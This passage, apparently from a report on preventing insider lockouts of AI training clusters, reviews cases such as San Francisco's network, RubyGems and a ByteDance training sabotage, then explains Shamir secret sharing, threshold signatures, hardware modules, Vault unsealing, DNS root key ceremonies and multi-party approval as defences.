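Control of the code was also in dispute. *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026), by Richard Schneeman, who joined Ruby Central's open source committee after the GitHub removals, reconstructs how the conflict arose. In late August 2025, five people had administrative rights over the project on GitHub, and Haught was not one of them. To remove anyone, he had to ask one of the five, who included Arko and Samuel Giddins, the two people Ruby Central wanted to remove. When Haught obtained the rights and would not give them up, several paid contributors quit. They believed that the maintainers controlled the code and that running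 the service gave Ruby Central no claim to it.

San Francisco's ownership was clear. Ruby Central paid for the service and held the AWS account, but its contributors did not accept that this gave it the right to control the code. A jointly run training cluster could face the same dispute if one partner pays for the machines and another maintains the software.

Ruby Central's lawyer alleged in a letter that Arko had committed a federal crime. Ruby Central's board later said that the organisation had not started litigation and was seeking an amicable resolution. An independent audit had been inconclusive because important logs no longer existed. This weakens the assurance Ruby Central gave in October 2025 that nobody had accessed users' personal data. Neither side has given a figure for the cost.

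### Sabotage of a training run at ByteDance

Only one of the incidents described here took place in AI training, and it was not a lockout. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had interfered with the training of one of its models. Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that he used malicious code. This appears to be the intern case cited earlier as an example of tampering.

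ByteDance never lost administrative control, as far as its public statements show. The intern disrupted his own team's training job, and the company dismissed him in August. It also informed his school and its industry partners.

Online rumours claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). Other rumours put the loss in the tens of millions. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said that the incident had not affected its commercial projects or online services. It also corrected reports about where the intern worked, saying that he belonged to the commercialisation technology team and had never worked in the company's AI Lab.

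ByteDance did not disclose the actual loss. Outsiders cannot check its version, and the company had good reason to play the incident down. The rumours are no more reliable, including the claim that the intern was angry about how his team divided its resources. The confirmed facts show that a junior team member could disrupt a training job, but not that he could have locked out the cluster's administrators.

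Sabotage of this kind can be hard to tell from ordinary faults. ByteDance's engineers restart training jobs by hand so often that a few deliberate failures could pass for bugs.

### What the lockouts have in common

All three lockouts began with access that an employer or operator had granted for ordinary work. They differ most in how the owners could recover.

| Case | What the insider controlled | Loss of control | Recovery | Legal outcome |
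|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2008 | The only working passwords to the city network | 12 days | Childs gave up the passwords | Four years in prison and about $1.49 million in restitution |
| New Jersey company, 2023 | Remote access sufficient to delete administrators' accounts | Not published | Not published | Guilty plea to extortion and intentional damage |
| RubyGems, 2025 | A shared cloud root password | More than 11 days, unnoticed | Password reset within four minutes of discovery | No litigation begun by Ruby Central |

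San Francisco's managers had a recovery feature and a sealed envelope, but the man they might need to overrule controlled both. Ruby Central had no special recovery plan, yet it regained control in minutes because its root account used an email address that belonged to the organisation. It also benefited from Arko's restraint, since anyone signed in as root might have tried to change that address, and Ruby Central would have noticed only if someone was watching for it.

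In San Francisco and at Ruby Central, the administrator changed a password when the organisation tried to take back control. Childs did so on the morning of his reassignment, and Arko changed the root password within hours of losing his role. Removing a powerful administrator is therefore dangerous, and both organisations handled it badly. San Francisco told a union representative about the meeting in advance, and a colleague phoned Childs with the news before it began. A password Arko knew still worked when Ruby Central announced that it was ending his access.

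Both organisations had also let control become concentrated for practical reasons. Tong needed Childs to finish the network. Ruby Central had no written instructions for running its service until a contractor began writing them in July 2025. That September, with Giddins leaving, it still relied on Arko to be on call. Developers racing to complete a training run may be just as reluctant to challenge the one engineer who can keep it going.

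When systems run well, an organization can overlook who controls them. Childs was the only administrator for over a year, and no major outage forced his employer to address it. Ruby Central would have discovered its loss of access on the first day if anyone had tried to sign in as root. It has since set up alerts for root sign-ins and password changes.

### Evidence from sabotage studies

A few cases cannot show how often lockouts happen or who usually causes them. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for patterns in a larger collection. Their *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined insider sabotage, not only lockouts, in critical infrastructure, the sectors that supply essential services. SC Magazine's *Secret Service report details traits of insider attacks* describes 49 cases from 1996 to 2002.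 In each, the insider tried to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person.

Of the 49 insiders, 59 per cent (about 29 people) were former employees or contractors at the time and 41 per cent (about 20) were current ones, according to Digital Insurance's *Profile of the Insider*. Technical jobs were held by 86 per cent. FCW's *Revenge of the nerds* (2005) quotes the finding that "almost all" had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. This does not establish what access each person still had at the time of the attack.

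A negative event at work triggered most of the attacks, and the insiders had planned 62 per cent of them in advance. The conflicts in San Francisco and at Ruby Central fit the pattern of workplace triggers. Rhyne's scheduled tasks fit the pattern of advance planning, but he demanded money, and the prosecutors' announcement mentions no grievance.

The study's cases predate cloud root accounts and today's training clusters. The sample is also small, and even with a random sample of 49, the share of former staff would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. No one could draw a random sample because there is no complete list of insider attacks, so the percentages describe only the incidents that came to light.

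The recorded cases also reveal little about how dangerous a given administrator is. Suppose that 100,000 administrators worked in these sectors and 45 of them committed sabotage. Only about one administrator in 2,200 would be a saboteur, even though nearly all the saboteurs were administrators. Similarly, former staff account for a large share of the cases, but showing that they are more dangerous than current staff would require knowing how many people in each group still had usable access.

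Court cases are a still narrower selection. Someone must notice the incident, identify a suspect and report it, and prosecutors must think they can prove intent. An employer that quietly pays a departing engineer for a password leaves no public record. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made its public statement only in October, after rumours had spread. Large losses are more likely to justify a prosecution, so court records probably overstate the typical loss.

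Prosecuted cases include almost no accidents. An engineer who dies with the only copy of an encryption key has committed no crime, though the owners may never recover their data. When a chief executive uses lawful authority to have colleagues' accounts closed, the dispute may end in a settlement or a civil court, and it may never become public. Prosecuted cases are also unlikely to include attempts that a second approver stopped, so they cannot show how often that safeguard succeeds.

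## Splitting a credential among several holders

Terry Childs could shut San Francisco out of its network because only he knew the password. Split knowledge prevents this by dividing a secret so that no single holder knows or can use the whole. How well it works depends on how the organisation divides the secret, who creates it, and what happens when the holders recombine it.

### Why half a password is a poor share

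Giving each of two people half of a password, the obvious way to split it, leaves each of them far fewer possibilities to try than an outsider has. Suppose the password has 16 random characters, chosen from the 94 that a standard keyboard can type. An outsider would have to search 94¹⁶ possibilities, about 3.7 × 10³¹, which would take about a trillion years on a machine that tests a trillion guesses a second. Someone with one half would have to search only 94⁸, about 6 × 10¹⁵, which would take the same machine less than two hours. Sign-in pages usually limit guessing, but nothing limits it when the password protects a file that the attacker has copied.

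LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* distinguishes insecure schemes, in which each share gives an attacker more information, from secure ones, which reveal nothing until the attacker has enough shares to recover the whole secret. Giving two people half of a password each is insecure by this standard, and the password is lost if either person loses their half.

Physical locks can require a minimum number of people to be present, but they quickly become impractical. *How to Share a Secret*, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979), begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Each of the 462 possible groups of five must be blocked by a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme enforces the same rule with one number per person.

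### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line, and three points with different x values determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx². In general, k such points determine a polynomial whose highest power of x is k − 1. To share a secret so that any k holders can recover it, a dealer makes the secret the constant term of such a polynomial, picks the other coefficients at random, and gives each holder one point on the curve.

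The scheme uses modular arithmetic, which replaces each number with its remainder after division by a fixed prime number. If the prime is 17, for example, 19 becomes 2. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks 3 and 2 at random as the other coefficients:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

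- Holder 1 receives f(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 receives f(2) = 19, which is 2 modulo 17.
- Holder 3 receives f(3) = 32, which is 15 modulo 17.

The dealer can make more shares from the same curve. Holder 4 would receive 15 and holder 5 would receive 2. Some values repeat, but the shares still differ because each includes the holder's number.

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results:

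3·10 − 3·2 + 15 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17

These multipliers work for any curve of this form. The x terms cancel because 3 − 6 + 3 = 0, the x² terms cancel because 3 − 12 + 9 = 0, and one copy of the constant remains. A different set of three holders would use different multipliers.

Now suppose holders 1 and 2 try to recover the secret without the third. From their shares, 10 and 2, they can work out that the secret is 24 plus the missing share, which is 7 plus the missing share modulo 17. A missing share of 0 would make the secret 7, and a missing share of 1 would make it 8. Each of the 17 possible shares gives a different secret, so every secret from 0 to 16 remains possible. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, these secrets are all equally likely, so the two holders know no more about the secret than someone with no shares.

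More computing power would not help them, since the two shares contain no information about the secret. Anyone could try all 17 values in this example, but real systems use primes too large for that. Even then, a share is no longer than the secret.

Shamir also suggested giving some people more shares than others. In a company where signing a cheque takes three shares, the president might hold three and so be able to sign alone, while each vice-president holds two and each executive one. On a training cluster, the same arrangement would let one person use the credential alone, which splitting it was supposed to prevent.

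### When the holders put the secret together

Shamir's scheme protects the secret only while it is in pieces. In his cheque example, executives insert cards into a signing device, which rebuilds the company's key, signs and then destroys the copy. Shamir points out that the device holds no secret between signatures, so it doesn't need protection against inspection. It does need protection against alteration, because someone who changed it beforehand could make it keep the key and then sign without the executives.

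If three administrators type their shares of a cloud root password into a laptop, whoever controls that laptop holds the whole password. Using a clean, offline computer in front of witnesses reduces the risk. If the system allows it, the organisation can also change the password after each use and split the new one.

A dishonest holder can also give a false share. If holder 3 enters 14 instead of 15, the calculation produces 4. The others have a wrong secret and cannot tell who caused the error, but holder 3 knows the true share was one higher and can work out that the correct secret is 5.

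Verifiable shares prevent this by having the dealer publish a disguised version of each coefficient when creating the shares. In the example, the dealer could raise 8 to the power of each coefficient and publish the remainder after dividing by 103. The coefficients 5, 3 and 2 become 14, 100 and 64. Holder 2 can then calculate 14 × 100² × 64⁴, which leaves a remainder of 64. That matches 8 raised to the power of holder 2's share, so the share is genuine. Anyone can test holder 3's share in the same way and would catch the false 14.

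With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to calculate the coefficients from the published values. But the protection depends on that calculation being hard, so using this form of checking means losing the basic scheme's guarantee, which holds however much computing power an attacker has.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures avoid reassembling the private key. A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In several common signature methods, the signer multiplies the private key by a number derived partly from the message. Each holder can do that multiplication separately, using only their own share of the key.

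Suppose the private key is the secret 5 from the earlier example and the message gives the number 4. The signature needs 4 × 5 = 20, or 3 modulo 17. Each holder multiplies their share by 4 and by their recovery multiplier:

- Holder 1 gets 4 × 3 × 10 = 120, or 1 modulo 17.
- Holder 2 gets 4 × (−3) × 2 = −24, or 10 modulo 17.
- Holder 3 gets 4 × 1 × 15 = 60, or 9 modulo 17.

The three results add up to 20, which is again 3, although nobody has calculated the key.

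The results would still give the shares away if sent in this form, because everyone knows the number 4 and the multipliers. Each holder therefore adds a random number to their result before sending it. The signature includes a disguised version of the sum of these random numbers, which lets a checker account for them. Each random number must be new, because a holder who uses one twice can expose their share.

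A compromised coordinating machine can block a threshold signature or submit the wrong message for signing, but it does not learn the key. Each holder still has to check the message on a device they trust, or honest holders may sign something harmful. The method also requires a system that accepts digital signatures, so it does not work for a website login where the whole password must be entered.

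### Hardware modules with operator cards

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Some modules let an organisation require a certain number of operators to insert their cards before the module will work. The key stays whole inside the device, so the operators share control over its use rather than each holding a piece of it.

This protects against the altered laptop because the key never reaches the computer that sends instructions to the module. That computer can still request the wrong signature once the cards have activated the module, so the operators need a way to confirm what the module is signing. They must also trust the module's manufacturer and anyone who can change its settings.

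The organisation also depends on the manufacturer for support. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that the operators of the internet's DNS root created a new root key in 2023 but abandoned it because their modules were reaching the end of support. They then switched vendors and made another key. ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that they looked for a replacement module that could keep its keys during long periods in storage without power.

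### Who creates the secret, and what happens when a holder leaves

The dealer in Shamir's scheme knows the secret and every share. An administrator who generates a root password on their own computer and then distributes the shares may keep a copy, and the split gives no protection against them.

A hardware module can generate the key internally and release only encrypted copies or shares. The holders can also create a key together. Each holder picks a random number, splits it with Shamir's scheme and gives one share to every holder. Each then adds up the shares they have received, and the totals are shares of the sum. If three holders working modulo 17 pick 6, 9 and 7, the sum is 22, so their joint key is 5, and none of them knows it. Verifiable shares let them confirm that nobody has dealt false ones.

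A departing holder still knows their share, and Shamir notes that deleting a share works only if nobody, including its holder, can still access it. He recommends drawing a new polynomial with the same constant term and giving the remaining holders new shares. In the example, the dealer could switch to 5 + 7x + x², which gives holders 1, 2 and 3 the shares 13, 6 and 1. These still combine to produce 5, but using the old share of 15 in place of the new 1 produces 2.

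The remaining holders also have to destroy their old shares, because any three from the old set still recover the secret. New shares do not help if the person leaving ever saw the whole secret. Ruby Central faced this problem with its AWS root password and could fix it only by changing the password.

### Unsealing a secrets store

HashiCorp's Vault, a secrets store, uses Shamir's scheme to protect its own start-up. According to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*, an encryption key protects the stored data, a root key protects the encryption key, and an unseal key protects the root key. By default, Vault splits the unseal key among several people.

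During its one-time setup, Vault generates the keys, produces the shares and creates an initial root token, a credential that can configure everything else. *HashiCorp Vault* (2026), an engineer's account of an installation, gives the default as five shares, any three of which suffice. It recommends revoking the root token after the initial configuration. Otherwise, whoever keeps the token has full power over the store without anyone else's share.

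The person who runs the set-up could also see all five shares. Vault can encrypt each share so that only its intended holder can read it.

Whenever a Vault server starts, it is sealed, which means it can find its stored data but cannot decrypt it, and programs cannot sign in. The holders enter their shares one at a time, in any order, and can use different computers. After the third share, Vault rebuilds the unseal key, decrypts the root key and keeps the root key in memory. If Vault runs on several servers, the holders have to repeat this for each one.

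The server then stays unsealed until it restarts, its storage fails or someone seals it again. While unsealed, it answers ordinary requests without involving the share holders, so the split protects a running server much less than a stopped one or a stolen disk. An administrator with permission to read a stored password can do so alone, and someone with full control of the server may be able to copy the root key from its memory.

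A single operator with root privileges can seal the store, so that staff can respond quickly to an intrusion. A hostile operator could also seal it to cut off a training cluster's programs from their passwords. Three share holders could open the store again, but the operator could keep resealing it until someone revoked that operator's access.

Many organisations find manual unsealing inconvenient and use automatic unsealing instead. An outside key service or a hardware module decrypts the root key at start-up, and people hold shares of a recovery key. Enough holders together can authorise sensitive operations such as creating a new root token, but HashiCorp warns that recovery keys cannot decrypt the root key. According to *Seal Unseal*, a guide from the vendor enclaive, if somebody permanently deletes the key in the outside service, nobody can recover the Vault, even from backups. The administrator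 of that service may therefore be able to destroy access to everything in the Vault, whatever the recovery key holders do.

### The key ceremonies for the DNS root

The domain name system (DNS) translates internet names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that DNS answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. IANA, the part of the internet body ICANN that manages the top level of the system, uses that key about four times a year to sign working keys. Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records, uses the working keys the rest of the time.

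IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires staff to generate the root key inside a hardware module at a planned ceremony. Each of the two secure sites has seven crypto officers, outside experts who cannot belong to ICANN, the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign. Three of a site's seven officers must take part before a module there will work.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out how a signing ceremony works:

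1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends a file with the public keys for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes. IANA's staff confirm the file's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, by telephone or another separate route.
2. On the day, the ceremony administrator and a witness enter the safe room with two controllers. One controller can open the safe with the modules, and the other can open the safe with the officers' deposit boxes.
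3. Each officer opens their own box, which takes both the officer's key and a guard key that the administrator holds. Inside is the officer's card.
4. Three cards go into the module one at a time. Enough officers must stay present for as long as the module is active.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's file. A Verisign representative reads out the fingerprint, or the software checks the file against the previous quarter's, and the module signs the keys.
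6. The administrator copies the signed keys and shuts down the module. Staff seal the cards and equipment in numbered tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

A signing ceremony needs at least nine people in these roles. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds an outside auditor and says staff try to bring four officers, in case one cannot complete their part. Afterwards IANA publishes the script, logs and camera footage, as it did for *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026).

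This much effort is practical because one ceremony covers a whole quarter. The staff divide the quarter into ten-day slots and prepare signatures for each, valid for 21 days so that they overlap. At a ceremony in El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026, for example, staff signed the keys for October to December, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). That quarter included the switch to a new root key on 11 October. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the switch went as planned, although ICANN was investigating reported problems on some systems.

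Recovery uses a different split. The sites' safes contain encrypted backups of the modules, which a separate master key decrypts. Seven other outsiders each keep a share of that master key, usually in a bank deposit box, and rebuilding it takes five shares. IANA forbids any person or organisation to hold the complete master key while it protects a key in use. Reading a backup therefore requires both the staff who have the backups and at least five of the share holders.

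When one of these holders retires, they normally pass their share to a successor in its sealed bag. This is much easier than Shamir's method of generating a new polynomial, but it relies on the bag to show that nobody has copied the share. Issuing new shares requires all seven holders to attend, and staff must then install a new master key in every module.

The crypto officers have less control over the key than the three-card rule suggests, because their cards stay in the operator's building. If the officers cannot attend and the existing signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes. The document also publishes the cards' shared PIN. Staff must film the event and record sworn or signed accounts of it. The operator could therefore act without the officers in an emergency,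 but would find it hard to do so unnoticed.

### Which cluster secrets suit splitting

The root key is suited to splitting because people rarely need the key and can plan for its use. Few of a training cluster's secrets meet both conditions, but some of the most powerful ones do.

The cloud root user is a good candidate for splitting, since staff rarely need it. A threshold signature will not work on an ordinary sign-in page, so the holders have to either combine their shares to rebuild the password or have different people hold the password and the MFA device, as AWS recommends. Either way, the organisation has to split control of the recovery mailbox and telephone as well.

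A master key for checkpoints is also well suited to splitting. The storage system can encrypt each checkpoint with a working key and use the master key only to protect the working keys. The organisation can keep the live master key in a hardware module and split a backup copy among several people, who would need to meet only if the module failed, not every time a run saves a checkpoint. Splitting the key does not stop a storage administrator who can already read decrypted checkpoints from copying them.

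Whoever holds the signing key for permitted code can decide what the cluster runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, would allow only tested and signed code on machines with direct access to the most sensitive model weights. A person who held the signing key alone could approve harmful code or refuse to sign a repair. Threshold signatures suit this key well, as does a module that requires several cards.

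But if engineers change training code several times a day, the organisation could copy the DNS arrangement, in which a group signs a working key that is valid for a limited period. The deployment pipeline would then use that key to sign daily releases. Whoever controls the pipeline could still sign harmful code until the key expired, so a shorter period limits the damage but requires the group to meet more often.

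Splitting does not suit credentials that programs use every minute, such as the scheduler's access to the servers or a training job's password for the storage system. If people had to supply the shares, the work would stop every time they were away. If a program collected the shares automatically, one machine would hold them all and its administrator could use the secret alone. An organisation can instead limit what each of these credentials permits, replace it often and require a second person to approve changes to it.

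## Requiring a second person's approval

Administrators restart jobs, repair storage and close accounts too often for every task to require several people with shares of a credential. An organisation can instead leave credentials whole and require multi-party authorization for dangerous actions. The computer system then blocks each such action until someone other than the requester approves it. When two people are involved, this is usually called dual authorization or two-person control.

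Whoever administers the program that enforces an approval rule may be able to change the rule or switch it off. Split knowledge relies on mathematics instead, so rights on the computers do not help someone who has too few shares. However, approval can take minutes rather than require a ceremony, can apply to a single action, and leaves no piece of a secret with a colleague who resigns.

### From request to expiry

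Suppose an engineer has to repair the storage system of a training cluster and does not normally have the rights to do so. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a tool for Google Cloud that handles requests of this kind. With such a tool, the repair would go roughly as follows:

1. The engineer asks for the storage administrator's role and gives a reason, such as the number of a fault report.
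2. The program checks that the engineer is eligible for the role. Eligibility gives no rights except the right to ask.
3. The program looks for colleagues who may approve. JIT Access lists the other people eligible for the same role on the same system, and the engineer chooses one.
4. The colleague reads the request and approves or refuses it. In JIT Access, the request is a digitally signed message that names the requester, the reviewer, the role, the system and the reason. It lapses after a set number of hours.
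5. If the colleague approves, the program grants the role for a limited time.
6. The engineer does the repair, and the system logs the work along with the request and the approval.
7. The role expires without anyone having to remember to withdraw it.

Time-limited access is useful even without an approver. Administrators request rights for a stated purpose, and the rights expire automatically. Ten administrators with permanent rights hold them for a combined 1,680 hours a week. If the team needs only three four-hour grants a week, the total falls to 12 hours, and someone who steals one administrator's password will probably get an account that has no administrative rights at the time.

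Ordinary practice can fall far short of requiring a second person's approval. *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, an internal guide from the marketing software company Emarsys, reports that all the company's developers and operators, including teams that never ran the live service, had permanent owner rights on all its Google Cloud projects. The Google feature that the guide describes grants rights for a limited time, but a customer can set it to approve requests automatically, in which case an insider would only have to request the rights to get them.

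Changes an administrator makes with temporary access remain after it expires. An administrator with four hours of full access could create a permanent account, so the organisation needs to compare the list of accounts and rights before and after each grant. Access can also expire before a long repair is finished. During the 53-hour stoppage in the Solar Open run, an engineer with one-day grants would have needed three in a row, the later ones perhaps at night.

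A colleague who approves a role also approves everything the role permits. Approving roles is a poor safeguard against lockouts, because the role that lets an engineer repair the identity system may also let them remove its other administrators. Each action that could lock people out needs its own approval. On a training cluster, these actions include removing an administrator, changing a recovery address, and deleting an encryption key or the last good checkpoint.

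### The US standard for dual authorization

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes dual authorization as control AC-3(2), which requires two authorised people to approve an action before it goes ahead. Under the control's text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, organisations choose which privileged commands or other actions need this approval. An organisation could therefore meet the control while leaving out the actions most likely to cause a lockout. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for two-party control over all systems used to develop advanced AI, and Thiergart and colleagues include dual authorization in their draft standard.

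NIST advises organisations to consider rotating approvers to reduce the risk that two people conspire. When the requester chooses the approver, as in JIT Access, an engineer with one accomplice can choose that person every time. If the program picked at random from ten eligible colleagues, the accomplice would get the request one time in ten. The engineer could still withdraw and resubmit the request until the accomplice was picked, so the log should include withdrawn requests. A published rota is weaker than a random draw because the pair can wait for the accomplice's turn.

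Rotation also requires more approvers. Each of them has to understand the system, and each has an account that someone could steal and use to approve a request.

NIST asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* preserves an older wording, under which organisations did not require dual authorization in those cases. Under the newer wording, each organisation weighs the danger of delay against the danger of one person acting alone.

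Organisations can reduce this conflict by treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. For example, one person could be allowed to pause a training run, but deleting its checkpoints would require two. A pause loses the work since the last checkpoint and the time until the restart. A hostile operator could still pause the run repeatedly, just as they could keep resealing a secrets store, until colleagues removed their access.

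The same approach can help when an intruder may have an administrator's credentials. A colleague acting alone could suspend the account for a few hours, but removing it permanently or suspending it again would require a second person's approval. Two feuding administrators could still race to suspend each other, but whoever was suspended would regain access when the suspension expired.

### Dividing the work

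Approval is one part of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it. Changing a cluster's access rules involves at least four duties: writing the change, approving it, installing it and keeping the record. *CC Separation of Duties*, guidance from the Missouri Office of Administration, gives a longer list of duties that different people should perform: development, testing, administration, physical security, IT security and account provisioning.

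| Duties in one person's hands | What that person could do |
|---|---|
| Writing and approving | Give themselves new rights without anyone else reading the change |
| Writing and installing | Install a different version from the one the approver read |
| Approving and keeping logs | Approve an accomplice's request and hide the approval |
| Installing and keeping logs | Install an unapproved change and erase the record |

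AC-5, NIST's separate control on this subject, specifies that security staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*.

A team as small as the Austrian university cluster's would struggle to fill all four duties and cover holidays. It could let the same person write and install changes if the deployment program accepts only the exact version a colleague approved. It could also ask a partner institution to keep the logs, though the partner would then see details of the cluster's operation.

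### Google's production systems

In an account last updated in June 2024, Google describes how it applies these ideas to the machines that run its services. Google says it aims for staff to have no permanent membership of the roles that control those machines. An eligible employee who needs such a role must give a business reason and get another authorised person's approval. The grant typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the employee must cite an ongoing production emergency.

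Most work should not need a grant. Staff send commands to safe proxies, which are programs that carry out a fixed set of commands on a person's behalf. A proxy can run a harmless command immediately, such as listing how much capacity a service is using, but it needs a second person's approval to delete data or shut down a service.

Google applies its strictest controls to the services that everything else depends on, such as identity and access management, and to Borg, which assigns jobs to machines as a training cluster's scheduler does. After each grant of access to the most critical services, a security team checks that the access was valid. Google also uses these reviews to improve its tools so that fewer people will need direct access.

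The only exception to the rule is that one person may log in to machines without approval to get out of a lockout. Google keeps the keys for these logins offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. If an approval system breaks, nobody can get approval through it to make repairs, so any organisation that relies on one needs another way in, such as an emergency account.

This is Google's description of itself, and the company acknowledges that individual services may need extra time to adopt the latest controls. Still, it shows that a very large operator considers approval practical for the equivalent of a scheduler and an identity provider. A smaller AI developer may find requiring approval harder, since Google built much of the software itself.

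### Who administers the approval system

An administrator who can change the approval rule without anyone else's agreement can directly or indirectly revoke every credential the rule protects. A company that introduces approvals for all its administrators could therefore create a new single point of control.

The administrator might exempt an action from the rule or add a friend to the list of approvers. The program itself needs the power to grant the roles people request, so anyone who can use its credential may be able to grant those roles without a request.

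Central control increases this risk. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practice at Google, recommends a common framework for access decisions. A single change to its settings can then add an approval requirement to selected actions across every service. Another could presumably remove the requirement just as widely, and Barrett and colleagues expect the access policy to become "one of the most security-sensitive pieces of configuration".

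The best remedy is to require a quorum, such as any three of five named people from different teams, for changes to the policy, the list of approvers or the program's code. The program should run on servers that the cluster's administrators cannot alter, because root access to those servers may be enough to bypass it. Both measures make mistakes harder to correct. Microsoft's Entra ID can already reach a state in which every administrator needs approval and nobody can give it, and a quorum for policy changes could slow recovery from a similar error.

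Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* describes an approval feature in Workspace, Google's office software. The feature covers six categories of settings, including security, domains and user groups. Customers can turn it on or off for each category, so before relying on it, they should find out whether one administrator can turn it off alone.

Approval software also checks accounts, and one person may control two of them. An identity administrator who can reset a colleague's password and replace the colleague's sign-in device could use that account to approve a request of their own. Microsoft advises customers to restrict privileged accounts on identity, management and security systems as well as on the critical systems. Applied to approvers, this could mean requiring a second person to approve any reset of their sign-in. An approver who lost a phone would then wait longer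 to regain access.

A similar problem arises if an engineer's AI agent submits a request and a second agent under the same engineer's control approves it, because only one person has made the decision. The program would have to trace each agent to the person responsible for it and refuse any approval that traces back to the same person as the request.

Barrett and colleagues describe a related weakness in large organisations, where everyone uses the same centrally managed workstations. An attacker who can compromise one workstation may be able to compromise both the requester's and the approver's. An insider who manages the workstations might be able to do the same. The chapter recommends that requesters also confirm very risky operations on a separate, hardened mobile device. The organisation then has to maintain two kinds of device, and it still needs a colleague's approval, because a dishonest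 requester would simply confirm on both.

### Routes around the rule

An approval rule in the scheduler does not affect someone who can log in to the scheduler's server. A rule covering only personal accounts also would not have stopped André Arko at Ruby Central, who used the shared root password.

Google identifies administrative access and the software that engineers install as the two main routes into a running service. To close the software route, it runs most services only from code that a colleague has reviewed. To control administrative access, it has replaced direct login for most staff with safe proxies or small tools that each perform a defined task. The few teams that still need direct login must get approval for it.

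These measures take a lot of work. Someone has to write a tool for each routine task, and engineers must still be able to deal with unforeseen faults. Google finds that compulsory code review can slow the early development of new systems and experiments on data that isn't sensitive, so it lets some programs run without review on separate machines. AI research consists largely of experiments, so a developer that copied this arrangement would have to decide when an experiment becomes important enough to move to the protected machines, and researchers in a hurry would have reason to delay the move.

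Vendors' approval features cover only the actions their designers chose. When Google announced the Workspace feature in April 2024, IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024) cited turning off multi-factor sign-in as an example of a protected action. Google's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend the feature because it helps prevent an attacker with one administrator's account from locking out the others. The feature would not protect a training cluster's storage, keys or hardware controllers, which have their own administrators.

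### Requests that approvers cannot judge

In San Francisco, a security officer and Terry Childs's manager agreed to let Childs turn off password recovery on the network devices. Password recovery was the manager's fallback against Childs having sole control of them. A formal approval rule would probably have produced the same result, because the approvers did not recognise what they were giving up.

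Barrett and colleagues recommend asking for approval of small, exact actions where possible. A colleague learns very little from a request to "fix device settings" but can at least see the effect of a request to "disable password recovery on all departmental devices." The program could add a warning that only the current administrator will then be able to restore access.

The system must also carry out exactly what the approver saw. If the approver reads a summary but the program runs a separate script, the requester can make the script do something else. Google has a second person review each of its more flexible commands before a proxy runs it. This is slow, and the approvers must know nearly as much as the requester. If only one engineer understands the storage system, the organisation has to train a second before an approval rule can help much.

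### Habitual approval

Engineers at ByteDance restarted training jobs by hand about 105 times a day. If each restart had needed approval, the approvers would soon have stopped reading the requests closely. They might then have approved a request to remove an administrator among them just as quickly.

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Restarting a job from its own latest checkpoint is routine enough to leave to one person or to software. An insider could restart jobs to waste computing time, but approvers can save their attention for actions that the organisation could not easily reverse.

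Software can also check the stated reason for a request. Barrett and colleagues recommend tying each request to a structured record such as a fault report. The software can then confirm that the report exists, is still open and concerns the system to which access is requested, which it could not do with a free-text explanation. However, staff have to file a report for every fault, even at night, and an insider with access to the reporting system could still file a false one.

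Later audits can discourage careless approval, and the chapter suggests reviewing either all approvals of a given type or a percentage of them. Reviewing a percentage works better against repeated abuse than against a single act. If auditors examine one approval in ten at random, they have a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one of ten improper approvals but only a 10 per cent chance of seeing a single one. A lockout may require only one improper approval, so every approval that affects administrators' own access deserves a review. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can themselves become a formality.

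### Approvers who report to the requester

An engineer may hesitate to refuse a request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk", as Barrett and colleagues put it. They advise organisations to make sure people can say no before building an approval system, because the system has little value otherwise.

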